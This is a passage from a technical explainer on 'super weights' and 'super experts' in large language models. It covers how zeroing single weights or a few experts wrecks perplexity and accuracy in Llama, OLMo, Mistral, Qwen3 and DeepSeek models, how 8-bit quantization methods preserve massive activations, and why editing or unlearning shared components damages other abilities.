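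In Llama-7B, this search led to the weight from neuron 7,003 to coordinate 3,968 in layer 2, one of about 45 million weights in that matrix. Its large output is one of the massive activations that produce attention sinks. Removing the weight had these effects, with loads calculated from the perplexities:

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Load (nats) | Average accuracy on seven tests |
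|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | – | 70.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 0.07 | 69.2% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 5.4 | 35.1% |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 721 | 4.8 | 50.1% |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so a weight's size is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

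Zeroing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%. Restoring the activation recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy but reversed only a tenth of the increase in loss. Yu and colleagues conclude that the activation explains only part of the weight's importance. Zeroing the weight also changes the same coordinate at every other token, and restoring the activation doesn't undo those changes. The accuracy figure may be unreliable, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which could be a copying error.

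Random damage would rarely reveal this dependence on a single weight. A fault that zeroes one weight at random has about a one in seven billion chance of hitting Llama-7B's super weight, and deleting a random 1% of all weights would leave it intact 99% of the time.

### Which models have super weights?

Yu and colleagues found super weights in Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3 models. Most of the models they examined had at most three, and none had more than six. Training models to follow instructions did not change the positions of these weights.

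Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models from these families, using the published positions, and all five failed. Removing two weights raised OLMo-1B's perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951, and removing one raised Mistral-7B's to infinity. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A damaged model can still score well on such questions if it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

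Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two of the largest weights in each of five other models and found no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that not every model has super weights, but they chose these weights by size instead of looking for activation spikes. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, searched one of the five, Llama-3.2-1B, for spikes and found four weights whose removal reduced its output to repetitive text. The null results in the other four models are therefore inconclusive.

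Some models may lack super weights. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing massive activations barely harmed Gemma-2-9B or Phi-4, so the weights that create those activations might not matter much in those models either.

### Super experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Su and colleagues found that a handful of these experts create the model's massive activations. To identify these super experts, they looked in the layers where massive activations form for experts whose largest output was in the top 0.5% and more than a tenth of the highest in the model. They then removed them and averaged the scores on nine tests:

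| Model | Experts removed | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2% → 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3% → 43.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8% → 49.4% |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen experts changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 points in all three models.

Mixtral can lose far more experts if engineers choose carefully which ones to remove. In *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024), discarding two of the eight experts in every layer lowered its score on general tasks by about 2.9 points, and discarding four lowered it by about 7.1. Removing the one super expert lowered its score by 18.5 points, so losing half of the experts did less damage, although the two sets of tests may differ. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) reports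 better scores on most datasets after a search that kept four experts and merged others into them. A search that selects for performance is likely to keep a super expert, even if nobody knows that it exists.

Removing super experts also shows how poorly perplexity can predict performance on long tasks. When Su and colleagues removed ten of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, a load of 0.44 nats. But the average score on five tests of science, mathematics and programming fell from 75.6% to 1.8%. On mathematics problems, the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

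The damage appears to come from losing the attention sinks. In Qwen3, the router sends the first token strongly to the super experts, which build up its massive activations over three layers. When the super experts were removed, attention to that token fell by roughly 90%. Three experts in the last layer also produce extreme outputs, but too late to create the massive activations that earlier layers use. Removing those three raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

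Zeroing one weight in each of Qwen3's three super experts made its output repetitive and uninformative. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, found super weights in the same three experts. In his small, informal test, the other mixture-of-experts models still wrote coherent text after he zeroed candidate weights. Super experts occur in the Qwen, DeepSeek and Mixtral families, but the evidence that such models depend on single weights is strongest for Qwen3.

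### A large value in 8-bit storage

Networks often store each number in 16 bits. Using 8 bits halves the memory but allows only 256 different values. In a simple version of this compression, called quantization, a block of numbers shares one step size, and the computer stores each number as a whole number of steps from −127 to 127:

step = largest absolute value in the block / 127

stored number = original value / step, rounded.

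Suppose that a block contains 1,000 and three values near 1. The step is 1,000/127, or 7.87, so any value between −3.9 and 3.9 rounds to zero. Storing the 1,000 separately reduces the step to 1.2/127, or about 0.0094:

| Original value | Recovered, one shared step | Recovered, 1,000 stored separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.803 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.501 |

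Cutting the 1,000 down to 1.2 would also preserve the small values, but if the 1,000 is a massive activation that the network depends on, cutting it does nearly as much damage as setting it to zero. Engineers therefore have to keep the large value without using it to set the step for the others.

Yu and colleagues did this by replacing the largest activation with the median before rounding, then restoring it at 16-bit precision. In Llama-7B, plain 8-bit storage raised perplexity from 5.68 to 5.83, and holding out this one value brought it down to 5.74. In OLMo-7B, plain 8-bit storage raised perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70, and holding out the value brought it down to 7.80. Mistral-7B hardly benefited. Plain rounding did much less harm in these models than in the example, probably in part because each token's activations had their own step, so a massive activation affected the rounding only at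 its own token.

SmoothQuant, an earlier method, divides large activations by a factor and multiplies the weights applied to them by the same factor. Multiplying an activation of 1,000 by a weight of 0.02 gives 20, as does multiplying an activation of 10 by a weight of 2, but the 10 is much easier to store alongside values near 1. SmoothQuant gave a perplexity of 5.71 in Llama-7B, slightly better than holding out one value, but it needs sample text to choose the factors.

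Other methods rotate the axes of the activations and adjust the weights to match. With 4,096 coordinates, a suitable rotation spreads a single value of 1,000 into 4,096 values of magnitude about 15.6 (1,000/√4,096). Training the network so that outliers don't form, for example by adding gates to its attention heads, avoids most of the difficulty.

Large weights cause the same rounding problem. Engineers often give each group of 64 or 128 weights its own rounding step size, so that an outlier affects fewer other weights, but storing the extra step sizes takes memory. Yu and colleagues could use larger groups with less damage by limiting the outlying weights and restoring only the super weight to its exact value. Two existing methods already protected it. SqueezeLLM keeps 0.05% of the weights at 16-bit precision, and these always included the super weights. AWQ, which enlarges important weights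 before rounding, multiplied Llama-7B's super weight by 12.

### Editing a part that several tasks share

Compression should leave a model's behaviour unchanged, editing should change only one behaviour, and unlearning should remove only a particular ability or piece of knowledge. Deleting a component that other tasks also need achieves none of these goals.

Circuits for different tasks can share many components. In Li and Subramani's experiments, ablating a task's own circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks hurt performance on that task hardly more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. Deleting such a circuit to remove one ability would therefore damage the others almost as much. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, so smaller units make more selective edits possible.

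Subramanian and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2025) on neurons that help models recall a type of fact, such as which company makes a product. Some of these neurons helped with several types of fact, and deactivating the neurons for one type could affect recall of others.

Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, A has the direction (1, 0) and B the direction (−0.5, 0.87). Deleting everything along A's direction sets the first neuron to zero. When only B is active, a later neuron that reads B now receives 0.75 instead of 1. Subtracting A only when it is active avoids this side effect, but the network has to detect A on every input.

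An edit can target a single task when the network has parts specific to that task, like the heads that add the extra one in off-by-one addition. But an ability can survive an edit if other parts compensate for the missing one, which is called self-repair, or if the edit only suppressed the ability, in which case further training might bring it back.

Training only a network's most important weights can make it perform worse. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to answer science questions while changing only its largest weights, which they treated as super weights. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, whether they trained 100 or 8,192 of these weights. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they tried this with only one seed. A more common method, which makes coordinated changes across whole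 attention matrices and leaves the super weights unchanged, averaged 62.9% over ten seeds.
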